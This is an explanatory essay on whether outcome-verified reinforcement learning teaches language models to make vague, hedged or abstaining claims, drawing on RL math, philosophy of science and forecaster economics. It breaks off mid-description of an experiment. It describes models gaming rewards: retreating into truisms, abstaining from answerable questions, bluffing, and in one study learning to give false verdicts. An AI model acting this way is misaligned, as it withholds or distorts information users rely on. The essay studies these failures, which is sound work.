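# Do outcome-verified rewards teach models to make timid, hedged claims?

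## What an outcome-verified reward pays for, and four ways a claim can be timid

After a large language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further on tasks where they can score its answers. An outcome-verified reward is a score that a program or a second model gives after comparing an answer with the facts, a reference answer or a later event. Researchers usually call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits mathematics and code well, because the answers are short and easy to check. Researchers now also apply it to biographies, factual questions and forecasts of news events, where a model has far more choice over what it claims and how firmly. The question is whether such training pushes models towards claims that are easy to confirm but tell the reader little.

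A model asked when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the US state of Washington collapsed might give the correct date, 7 November 1940. It might instead answer "at some point in the twentieth century", which is true but nearly useless, or "I don't know". A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, so the reward for each of these answers depends on what counts as passing. The table adds a wrong date for comparison.

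| Answer | Reward if it must match the reference answer | Reward if it must not contradict retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| "7 November 1940" | 1 | 1 |
| "3 March 1938" | 0 | 0 |
| "At some point in the twentieth century" | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is the usual design. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this design gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident right answer, and gives an abstention (declining to answer) as little as an error. The right-hand column follows the design tested in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). Its checker searches retrieved web pages for anything that contradicts the answer, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds nothing. No page would contradict "I don't know" or "the twentieth century", so both get the same reward as the full date.

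The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, makes finer distinctions than either column (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedge is wording such as "may" or "possibly" that weakens a commitment. A two-valued reward has to fit these five outcomes into two, and the ranking itself has no separate place for an answer that is true but vague.

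### From a score to a changed model

During training, the model produces several answers to each prompt, the checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. This loop repeats with new prompts. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, ran it for 10,400 steps on its model R1-Zero, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question.

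DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt, and turns the reward r of answer i into an "advantage" A:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers the bridge question eight times: three times with the right date, three times with a wrong date, once with "the twentieth century" and once with "I don't know". If the check requires a match with the reference, only the three right answers get a reward of 1. Their advantage is +1.29, and the other five answers get −0.77. If the check only rejects answers that contradict the reference, five answers get a reward of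 1. The wrong dates then get −1.29, while the vague answer and "I don't know" get +0.77, the same as the right date, so training makes them more likely instead of less.

The curve also magnifies rare successes. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its answers were wrong. In the original version of GRPO, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so a "probably" in a rewarded answer becomes more likely along with the words around it, whether or not it helped earn the reward.

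The starting model matters because training can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training did so 99.9% of the time afterwards. A model that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 attempts still never did after training. By the same logic, a model with no habit of hedging or abstaining would be slow to develop one from a sparse reward, even if the reward favored it.

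Most versions of the loop include a brake, the KL penalty. It is a training cost for drifting away from the original model's distribution of answers, and the algorithm maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. To compute it, one draws answers from the trained model, takes for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and averages. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% adds about 3.9 to that average each time it comes up. The coefficient β sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, at which such an answer costs about 0.16 out of a possible reward of 1. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, at which it costs 0.004, and Damani and colleagues left the penalty out altogether.

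The value of β can determine whether a model turns timid. With β at 0.001, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Tripling β to 0.003 stopped this. The contradiction check was the same in both runs and the reward did not favor informative answers, so the stronger pull toward the original model's habits kept them informative.

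### Where the score comes from

A reference answer gives the clearest signal. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a rule compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, and for programming tasks the system runs the model's code against prepared tests. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade answers, for these tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in long training runs, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

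Long factual answers have no single reference answer, so researchers check them against retrieved documents. These checks vary in strictness. Chen, Asai and colleagues judge the response as a whole and check only whether the documents contradict it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) break the response into single claims and count how many the search results support. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict passes the first check but fails the second.

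For forecasts, the reward depends on what later happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on true-or-false questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and supplied only news articles from before the prediction date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewards stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses questions whose outcomes are not yet known. The system waits until the date when the outcome should be known, looks it up, and then computes the reward.

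The fourth source is a model acting as judge. It has the loosest link to the facts because it judges wording, which can be interpreted in more than one way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that satisfy the literal wording of a judge's criteria while violating their intended meaning. Hedging is one way to do this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images and has a judge compare their claims, cuts the reward of any caption with too many "X or Y" phrases for its length. In practice the four sources overlap, since a model usually reads the evidence when it consists of many web pages.

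### Four forms of timidity and one test

A claim is timid if the speaker says less, or says it less firmly, than their evidence supports. This doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or how cautious it sounds. Someone who puts the chance of a coin landing heads at 50% is not being timid, because nobody has evidence for a bolder figure.

The bridge example illustrates weak content. If a model would give 7 November 1940 nearly every time someone asked for the date, then "the twentieth century" leaves out information the model has. If its answers would scatter between 1930 and 1955, then "around the middle of the century" accurately reflects what it knows.

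Hedging words weaken the commitment to a claim without changing its content. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona et al., 2024) offers a way to measure this. It scores each assertion from 0 to 1 on how decisively the answer words it and on how confident the model is in it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores. If "it may have been 1940" scores 0.5 for decisiveness, it is perfectly faithful when the model's confidence is 0.5. When the model's confidence is 0.9, faithfulness falls to 0.6 because of what the paper calls unnecessary hedging. Firm wording with low confidence lowers the score in the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec applies a similar standard in an example where a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a fixed string of characters that many programming tutorials print. Stating the correct hash plainly is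 a good answer, and prefacing it with "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault.

Abstaining can also be honest when the speaker has no leading guess. More often, the speaker has a guess with some support, and abstaining withholds it from the reader. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often have similar confidence scores. They propose giving the doubtful answers with hedges that match the model's confidence, so that the reader still gets them.

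The last form of timidity is shading a stated probability towards 50% or towards the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen in general. For example, a forecaster whose evidence supports 85% may report 65%. This is hard to detect from the outside. Yona and colleagues describe a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the system has no evidence that would separate the questions, 0.6 is all it can honestly report, but if it does have such evidence, it is withholding it, and a calibration check won't show that.

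Judging whether a claim is timid requires knowing what evidence the speaker had. Nobody can observe this directly in a language model, so researchers use stand-ins. One is to ask the same question repeatedly. A model that keeps giving the same answer counts as confident, and one that contradicts itself counts as unsure. Another is to read the model's internal activations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles until it routinely gave a false verdict that was highly rewarded. A simple classifier, which they had fitted to the model's activations before the training, could still read the true verdict from them afterwards. At least in that case, the gap between what the model said and what it represented internally was measurable. Neither stand-in detects when a model is consistently and confidently wrong, but such errors, which Yona and colleagues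 call honest mistakes, are not timidity.

### Bluffing or caution

Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how outcome-verified rewards affect a model's claims. One is that models will learn to bluff rather than become timid. Damani and colleagues argue that when a reward treats an abstention like an error, guessing carries no penalty, so training will produce overconfident guessers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that refusal rates often collapse after such training, and that more heavily trained models attempt far more factual questions.

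The other prediction is that outcome-verified rewards make models more cautious. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded long answers only for factual precision, which is the share of claims that the checker finds supported, and the answers became much shorter and less detailed. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts, and it is much easier to produce.

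Training runs support both predictions, which do not conflict because the runs gave the models different choices. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show how one mechanism can produce either result. Their reward schemes give one response a fixed reward b without checking it, and another response a reward r only if it passes a check, which happens with probability p. As a first approximation, training favours the checked response when p × r is greater than b and the unchecked one when it is smaller. In one experiment, the model inspects a computer program. The unchecked response is "this program is correct", and the checked one is "this program has a bug", together with an input that triggers the bug. When b is too high, the model learns to call faulty programs correct, which is a bluff. In another experiment, the model is given school mathematics problems. The unchecked response is "I don't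 know", and the checked one is an answer. When b is too high here, the model learns to say "I don't know" to problems it could often have solved.

When the bridge question has a reference answer, a model can only name a date or abstain. A wrong date scores no lower than an abstention, so the model loses nothing by guessing. If the prompt is "Tell me about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge" and the reward is factual precision, the model also chooses which claims to make. It can give the date, wind speed and cause of the collapse and risk getting some of them wrong, or it can say only that the bridge is in Washington State and receive the full reward.

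## Why a model that chooses its own claims is paid to choose safe ones

The safe answer about the bridge earns more for a reason that applies to any speaker, human or machine. Suppose the reward is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and the checker makes no mistakes. The expected reward of a claim A is then P(A), the probability that A is true on the speaker's evidence. Now suppose A entails a second claim B, so that B is true in every situation where A is. "The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940" entails "the bridge collapsed in 1940", which entails "the bridge collapsed in the twentieth century". For any such pair,

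P(B) = P(A) + P(B is true but A is not)

The last term can't be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A), and weakening a claim never lowers its expected reward. For example, "A or B" is at least as likely to be true as "A". Adding a detail to an answer never makes the whole answer more likely to be true.

The last term also measures how much the model gains by making its claim vaguer. A model that is certain of the date gains nothing by saying "the twentieth century" instead, because it assigns no probability to the vague claim being true and the exact one false, so it expects a reward of 1 for either. The gain is large only when the model is unsure, which is also when some vagueness is honest. But even after a claim is as vague as the evidence requires, making it vaguer raises the expected reward slightly or leaves it unchanged.

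### A forecast of revenue

Suppose a model has to give a range for a firm's revenue next year. Its evidence supports a normal distribution with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The model may choose any range, and it gets a reward of 1 if the true figure falls inside.

| Claim ($ million) | Expected reward | Gain from moving each limit out by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "99 to 101" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
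| "95 to 105" | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| "80 to 120" | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| "Above 50" | almost 1 | about 0.0000001 |

"Above 50" has the highest expected reward and is the least useful claim. It's also timid in the sense defined earlier, because it leaves out the model's estimate that the figure is probably close to 100. "80 to 120" is harder to fault, because it describes the model's uncertainty fairly well. A reader might learn even more from "about 100, give or take 10", but a true-or-false checker has no obvious way to score that.

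In the right-hand column, widening the claim from "95 to 105" to "80 to 120" raises the expected reward by 0.57, while widening it further to "above 50" adds less than 0.05. A modest incentive to be specific could therefore stop the model from widening its claim until it is empty, but keeping the model at "95 to 105" would take a much stronger one.

The result changes if the model, with the same beliefs and the same reward, must give next year's revenue as a single figure to the nearest million. No figure entails another, so the model can't choose a weaker claim such as "above 50". Its best answer is the most probable figure, 100, which it states flatly even though that figure has only about a 4% chance of being right. Mathematics problems with one required answer and multiple-choice tests have the same form. They leave no room for timid content, and the danger is the bluffing that Damani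 and colleagues describe.

Many real questions leave the model only some choice over what to claim. "When did the bridge collapse?" fixes the subject, but if the checker accepts "in the 1940s", the model can choose how precise to be.

### Content and probability in philosophy

Popper (1959) described this conflict in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He defined a statement's empirical content as the set of possible observations that would refute it. The more observations a statement rules out, the more information it gives about the world, and the more chances it has to be wrong. Popper held that a statement's "logical probability", the probability it has by virtue of its logical form, falls as its falsifiability rises.

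One of his examples shows two ways to weaken a claim. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" entails "all orbits of planets are circles", which covers fewer bodies. It also entails "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", which describes the orbits less precisely, because a circle is a special case of an ellipse. A language model can weaken a claim in either way, by describing one of the firm's divisions instead of all of them or by giving a wider range for the whole firm.

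The two weaker laws in this example don't entail each other. Popper treated such pairs as impossible to rank by this method, and the entailment argument can't rank them either. Between two unrelated claims, a binary reward favors the more probable one, which may well be the more informative. A model that knows the exact date of the collapse but little about the bridge's designer is more likely to be rewarded for giving the date than for making a vague remark about the designer's training. So the reward also encourages the model to choose the subjects it knows best.

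Popper wanted scientists to prefer the theories they could test most severely, which is nearly the opposite of what a binary reward encourages. But a reward for falsifiability alone would favor contradictions, because on his scale a statement that is true whatever happens has a falsifiability of 0 and a self-contradiction has a falsifiability of 1.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi put both aims into one formula. *Gambling with Truth*, his book of 1967, began a line of work that treats truth and information as the basic values of inquiry, as *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes. On Levi's account, an inquirer deciding whether to accept a claim A should maximize

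α × Q(A) + (1 − α) × Cont(A)

where Q(A) is the probability of A on the inquirer's evidence, Cont(A) is its informational value, and α sets the weight of truth against information. Cont(A) is 1 minus a second probability, which reflects how much room the claim leaves open, and not how likely it is on the evidence. With α at 1 the formula is exactly the expected binary reward.

In the revenue example, suppose that any figure from 0 to 200 counts as equally open beforehand. The informational value is then 0.99 for "99 to 101", 0.80 for "80 to 120" and 0.25 for "above 50". If truth and information have equal weight, the four claims in the table score 0.53, 0.67, 0.88 and 0.63. "80 to 120" scores highest and is very close to the best possible range.

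That result depends on which values were assumed possible beforehand. If they run from 0 to 1,000 instead, the best range widens to about 73 to 127. Popper warned in a note to his book that any measure for comparing all statements must contain an arbitrary element that logic doesn't supply. Anyone who rewards a model for information has to choose that element.

### People who prefer a near miss

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) examines how people make this trade-off in practice. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference. One question concerned the number of UN member countries in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct number was 159. 90% judged the narrow range better, although only the wide one contained the correct number.

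Yaniv and Foster explain such choices by measuring an error against the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = (true value − midpoint of the range) / width of the range

The error, measured as the distance from the range's midpoint to the true value divided by the range's width, is 14/10, or 1.4, for "140 to 150" and −16/250, or about −0.06, for "50 to 300". In the model, a listener weighs the size of this error against the width of the range. Widening a range reduces the error but makes the estimate less informative. The 90% who preferred the narrow range accepted a moderate miss in return for a much more informative estimate. A binary reward would have given the narrow estimate 0 and the wide one 1.

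Speakers seem to make a similar trade. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose among scales of different coarseness, such as decades or centuries for a date, and answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. The second group gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, and these contained the truth 43% of the time. The third group gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus margin, and their ranges contained the truth 45% of the time.

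The second group, which was told to be 95% sure, did not give significantly wider ranges than the other two. Its typical member would have had to make the ranges 17 times wider to be right 95% of the time. But within each group, people gave wider ranges on the questions where their errors were larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. A listener who heard a range of one decade could expect an error of between zero and two decades, but couldn't count on the range containing the truth.

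The usual explanation for ranges this narrow is overconfidence, and these three experiments can't rule it out. In a blog post, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people may instead be making guesses, which they want to be broad enough to be right but narrow enough to be worth hearing. The United Nations question is better evidence for this second view, because respondents already knew the answer and still preferred the narrow estimate, which was wrong.

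Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied how people answer when they know too little to be both informative and likely to be right. Respondents could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often gave informative answers in which they had little confidence. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid choosing between an informative answer and one that was likely to be right.

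Yaniv and Foster also suggest that people favor informative estimates because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often learns only later whether it was accurate. The speaker's reward for being informative therefore comes first. Training on outcomes alone removes that early reward, because it scores the model only on whether its answer was right, not on how informative it was.

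### What holds a trained model back

If weaker claims never earn less, one might expect every model trained this way to end up giving truisms. The KL penalty, the training cost for drifting away from the original model, is one reason why that needn't happen. The distribution of answers that maximizes the reward minus this penalty has a known formula, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives for training on verifiable rewards:

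new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A binary reward multiplies the weight of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of every failing answer unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which makes that factor about 72 billion, so failing answers almost disappear. The passing answers stay in the same proportions to each other because they are all multiplied by the same factor.

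*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when the penalty's weight β is zero, any model that gives only passing answers earns the maximum reward. That includes a model that always gives the same truism, one that gives every correct and detailed answer it can, and infinitely many mixtures of the two. Any positive β makes a single distribution optimal. As β shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its failing answers removed. Of all the models that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the original.

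The filtered model isn't neutral about detail, because detailed answers fail more often. Suppose a model writes biographies with either 20 claims or 5, each claim is right with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and one error makes the whole answer fail. The chance that an answer is free of errors is

- 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 with 20 claims
- 0.95⁵ = 0.77 with 5 claims

If the original model wrote half its answers in each style, detailed answers make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.77), or about 32%, of those that pass. That is a mild drop from 50%. Empty answers also stay rare. If the original model gave a 20-claim biography 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, a truism that always passes, the filtered model would give the truism less than 3% of the time.

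Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the same property in the 2026 version of their paper. They prove that their all-or-nothing reward makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. In their summary for lay readers, they conclude that models can't cheat by being vaguer or shorter. That conclusion is too strong. In the biography example, the relative probabilities of error-free answers stay the same, but the average answer still gets shorter.

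### What real training adds

The calculation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each question, and so remove the wrong biographies while keeping the right ones. Training can do this only if the model has some sign of which claims are wrong. If all its claims look equally likely to be right, the model can learn only how often to write 20 claims and how often to write 5. Writing 20 gets an average reward of 0.36, and writing 5 gets 0.77. These averages replace the 1 and 0 in the formula, which greatly changes the share of detailed answers at the optimum.

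| β | Share of 20-claim answers if training can pick out the error-free ones | Share if training can only change the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 | 32% | 0.003% |

With a weak penalty, the shift to short answers is mild in the middle column and almost complete in the right-hand one. The model's ability to tell which of its own claims are doubtful therefore protects detail more than the penalty does. Real models have some of this ability. The training by Chen and colleagues cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped wrong claims.

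Dymetman describes a more general version of the problem. A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case training produces a different one. When the penalty is weak, the result depends on the difference in pass rates. Suppose one model passes 98% of the time by keeping to a few stock answers, while another passes 93% of the time and keeps most of the original variety. At β = 0.001, training favors the first unless its KL divergence from the original model is more than 50 units higher than the second's. For comparison, a model that gave stock answers half the time and now gives them every time, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of only 0.7 units.

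Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no direct way to make the third match the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained model gave 97% of its probability to 000 alone.

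This toy world shows that a weak penalty favors whichever passing answers a model can produce most reliably. When a model writes about the real world, short, general statements are likely candidates for those answers. The toy world isn't direct evidence of timidity, because nothing in it is vague or informative. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models.

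The path training takes also matters. Dymetman tried a version of the small model that could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed when the penalty was weak, because the early steps pushed it towards a single passing sequence before it could get near the optimum. Starting from a model that had already been trained under a stronger penalty made the collapse much less severe.

This helps to explain why tripling β from 0.001 to 0.003 ended very short answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The formula for the optimum can't explain it, because the factor in favor of passing answers is astronomically large at both values, exp(1000) and exp(333), which makes the ideal end points practically the same. The stronger penalty must have changed the path training took, or how far along it the model was when training stopped. A β of 0.001 is also not always too weak. Chen and colleagues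 report using it in their main run on Qwen3-8B, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the quality of answers, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. They also stopped any run in which the score on a test of general ability had dropped by more than 10%, a safeguard that the formula leaves out.

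## How human forecasters behave when they are judged by results

Employers and clients have long judged human forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Economists have studied whether this makes forecasters cautious, and their theories predict caution under one way of judging and exaggeration under another. Most of this research concerns single figures, such as next year's growth rate. With a single figure, the timid choice is to report a number closer to what everyone already expects, because the forecaster can't give a wider range.

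### Why a forecaster might shade a forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model a forecaster who wants to be known as well informed. The forecaster and "the market", the employers and clients who decide what the forecaster is worth, start with the same expectation of the outcome, based on public information. The forecaster then receives a private signal, which is noisy evidence about the outcome that nobody else has. More able forecasters tend to get more accurate signals, but neither the forecaster nor the market knows how able this forecaster is.

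The forecaster publishes a figure, and later everyone sees the outcome. The market infers the signal that must have produced the forecast and compares that signal with the outcome. The closer the two are, the more skilled the forecaster appears.

Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, the forecaster's signal points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. The forecaster's best estimate is the midpoint, so the honest forecast is 4%. A market that expects honesty can infer from this forecast that the signal was 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so the market will probably find that the signal was about two points too high. The forecaster would look better if the market believed the signal had been 4%. An honest forecaster with that signal would report 3%, so this forecaster reports 3% instead of 4%.

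The general formulas give the same figures. If w is the weight that the signal deserves,

honest forecast = w × signal + (1 − w) × public expectation

shaded forecast = w² × signal + (1 − w²) × public expectation

When w is one half, the first is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the second is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. They differ by w(1 − w) times the distance between the public expectation and the signal. This difference is largest when the two sources are equally reliable, and it disappears when the signal is perfect or the public knows nothing in advance.

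The table compares four possible forecasts, assuming that after the forecaster combines both sources, their remaining uncertainty about growth has a variance of 1.

| Forecast | Signal the market infers | Average squared gap between that signal and the outcome | Average squared error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The honest forecast of 4 has the smallest expected squared error, but it makes the forecaster's private evidence look poor. A forecast of 3 makes that evidence look as good as possible but doubles the expected squared error. Forecasting 3 is timid in the sense used earlier, because the forecaster's evidence supports 4.

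Shading helps the forecaster only because the market is judging the signal behind the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that if the market commits in advance to scoring the forecast by the size of its error, the forecaster does best by reporting 4.

### What happens when the market expects shading

A market that knows about the shading can reverse it too, so it again infers a signal of 6 from a report of 3. The forecaster still wants the market to infer a signal of 4, and must now report 2.5. If the market adjusts for that as well, the next report is 2.25, and so on towards 2. No reporting rule that lets the market recover the exact signal can last, because the forecaster always gains by departing from it.

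Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a cruder form of communication can last, in which the forecaster says only whether the signal was above or below the public expectation. In the example, with the same variance as in the table, the market understands "above" as a forecast of about 2.8 and "below" as about 1.2. Forecasters with signals of 6 and 2.1 both say "above". These forecasts are no longer biased, since growth averages 2.8 when forecasters say "above", but they convey only the direction of the evidence, not its strength.

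In this example, the public expectation alone has an average squared error of 2. An honest forecast reduces the error to 1. The cruder message reduces it to about 1.36, so it achieves about 64% of the honest forecast's improvement. The cruder message mainly hurts readers who need to distinguish strong evidence from weak. In another, worse stable outcome, the forecaster says the same thing whatever the signal, and the market learns nothing.

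The prediction of caution assumes that forecasters don't know their own ability. Able forecasters have better evidence, so they more often have good reason to depart from the public expectation. Those who know they are able may therefore exaggerate to show it. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) treats the problem more generally and finds that, when experts know their ability, the direction of their bias depends on what the evaluator thinks they are reporting. They are still cautious if the evaluator expects their raw signal, but they exaggerate if the evaluator expects their best estimate.

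### Contests reward standing out

Some forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest to the actual result. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, has run a regular survey of economists and written about the most accurate forecaster. A contest like this can lead forecasters to give different predictions even when they have the same information.

Suppose eight forecasters all know that growth will be high with probability 60% and low with probability 40%, and those who are right share a prize of 1 equally. If all eight say "high", each can expect 0.6 / 8, or 0.075. A forecaster who then switches to "low" can expect 0.4, because nobody else would share the prize. Once five say "high" and three say "low", nobody gains by switching. Each of the five can expect 0.12, and each of the three about 0.13.

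In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) find the same pattern in a model of the forecasting business. Regular clients follow a forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. In the model, economists with identical expectations publish different forecasts, and the distribution of those forecasts mimics the true probabilities of the outcomes, much as the eight forecasters split roughly 60 to 40.

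Ottaviani and Sørensen add private signals to a contest with very many entrants. Most entrants' forecasts lie near the public expectation, so a forecaster who is right far from it shares the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly beyond the honest forecast, away from the public expectation, barely reduces the chance of being right but noticeably reduces how many people would share the prize. In the example with a public expectation of 2 and a private signal of 6, the contest forecast is about 4.5, compared with 4 for an honest forecaster and 3 for one who shades toward the public expectation.

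A reader who knows the rules of the contest can undo this exaggeration and recover the signal exactly, which isn't possible when a forecaster says only "above" or "below". A contest can therefore leave an informed reader with more information than a concern for reputation would, even though each published figure is less accurate than an honest one.

Real forecasters often care about both winning a contest and their reputation. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines these motives in one model. In it, forecasters exaggerate when the contest matters more and shade their forecasts toward the consensus when reputation matters more. At one exact balance, the two effects cancel out. When reputation is all that matters, forecasts become coarse again.

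### What economic forecasters do

Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week* and found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate predictions as they become older and more established. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that "what they get paid for is their reputation". The result fits the theory if young forecasters are still unsure of their ability and older ones know how good they are.

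*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), however, reports results that contradict Lamont's, from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. That survey does not publish forecasters' names, which might weaken any concern for reputation or publicity. Marinovic and colleagues nevertheless found that its forecasts were more spread out than those in a survey that does publish names. They also note that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same figures they have prepared for publication, which may complicate the comparison.

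Laster and colleagues tested their model on twenty years of US growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The average forecast was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster's, so most forecasters could have improved their accuracy by copying it, yet many departed from it substantially and regularly. They found that the size of these departures varied by the forecaster's industry, as their model predicts, and was largest where pay depends most on publicity.

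Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts for 1972 to 2004 to estimate how much weight forecasters give their private information. The estimated weight was 0.27, while an honest forecaster with equally good information would have used 0.13. This suggests that the forecasters exaggerated. The estimated role of reputation was too small to distinguish from zero. The results can't establish that a contest caused the exaggeration, because forecasters who overrate their own information would behave the same way.

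Research on financial analysts is also divided. Marinovic and colleagues describe studies that find exaggeration in analysts' forecasts and one that finds signs of herding, or moving towards the consensus, in their stock recommendations. Several studies find that less experienced analysts herd more, as one would expect if they still have to earn a reputation.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann's *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996) tested a different strategic explanation. When forecasters revise a prediction several times, the pattern of revisions hints at their ability before anyone knows the outcome. Strategic forecasters should therefore imitate the patterns typical of able forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann instead found biases typical of forecasters with large errors. They rejected their strategic models and concluded that the evidence was consistent with behavioral explanations, in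 which forecasters make genuine mistakes.

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, warns that common tests can detect herding or exaggeration where there is neither. Of the 20 earlier studies the paper lists, seven report herding, ten report exaggeration or deliberately extreme forecasts, and three report both or neither. Clements applied three tests to US forecasts of inflation and output growth, using about 150 forecasters for each time horizon.

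One test is whether forecasters who are above the consensus later revise their figures down. About 60% of the inflation forecasters showed a pattern like this, which suggests herding. Another test is whether forecasters who are above the consensus also tend to be above the eventual outcome. About half of the inflation forecasters showed this pattern, which suggests exaggeration.

Random error can produce both results. Suppose the consensus is 2%, a forecaster's evidence supports 2.5%, and an error in the forecaster's model raises the published forecast to 3%. Next quarter the error is gone and the forecast returns to 2.5%, which looks like a move towards the consensus. If the outcome is 2.5%, the original forecast was also too far from the consensus, which looks like exaggeration. A third test, which this kind of error doesn't distort, rarely found either behavior. Random error would also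 make the forecasters' information look worse than it was, creating a gap like the one between 0.27 and 0.13 in the *Business Week* estimate. The field data therefore give weak support to both theories.

### A laboratory test

The experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) controlled what forecasters knew and how they were judged. It used balls with an outer shell and a hidden core. The shell and core were each blue or orange. Each ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched, or an uninformative urn, in which the shell's color was unrelated to the core's.

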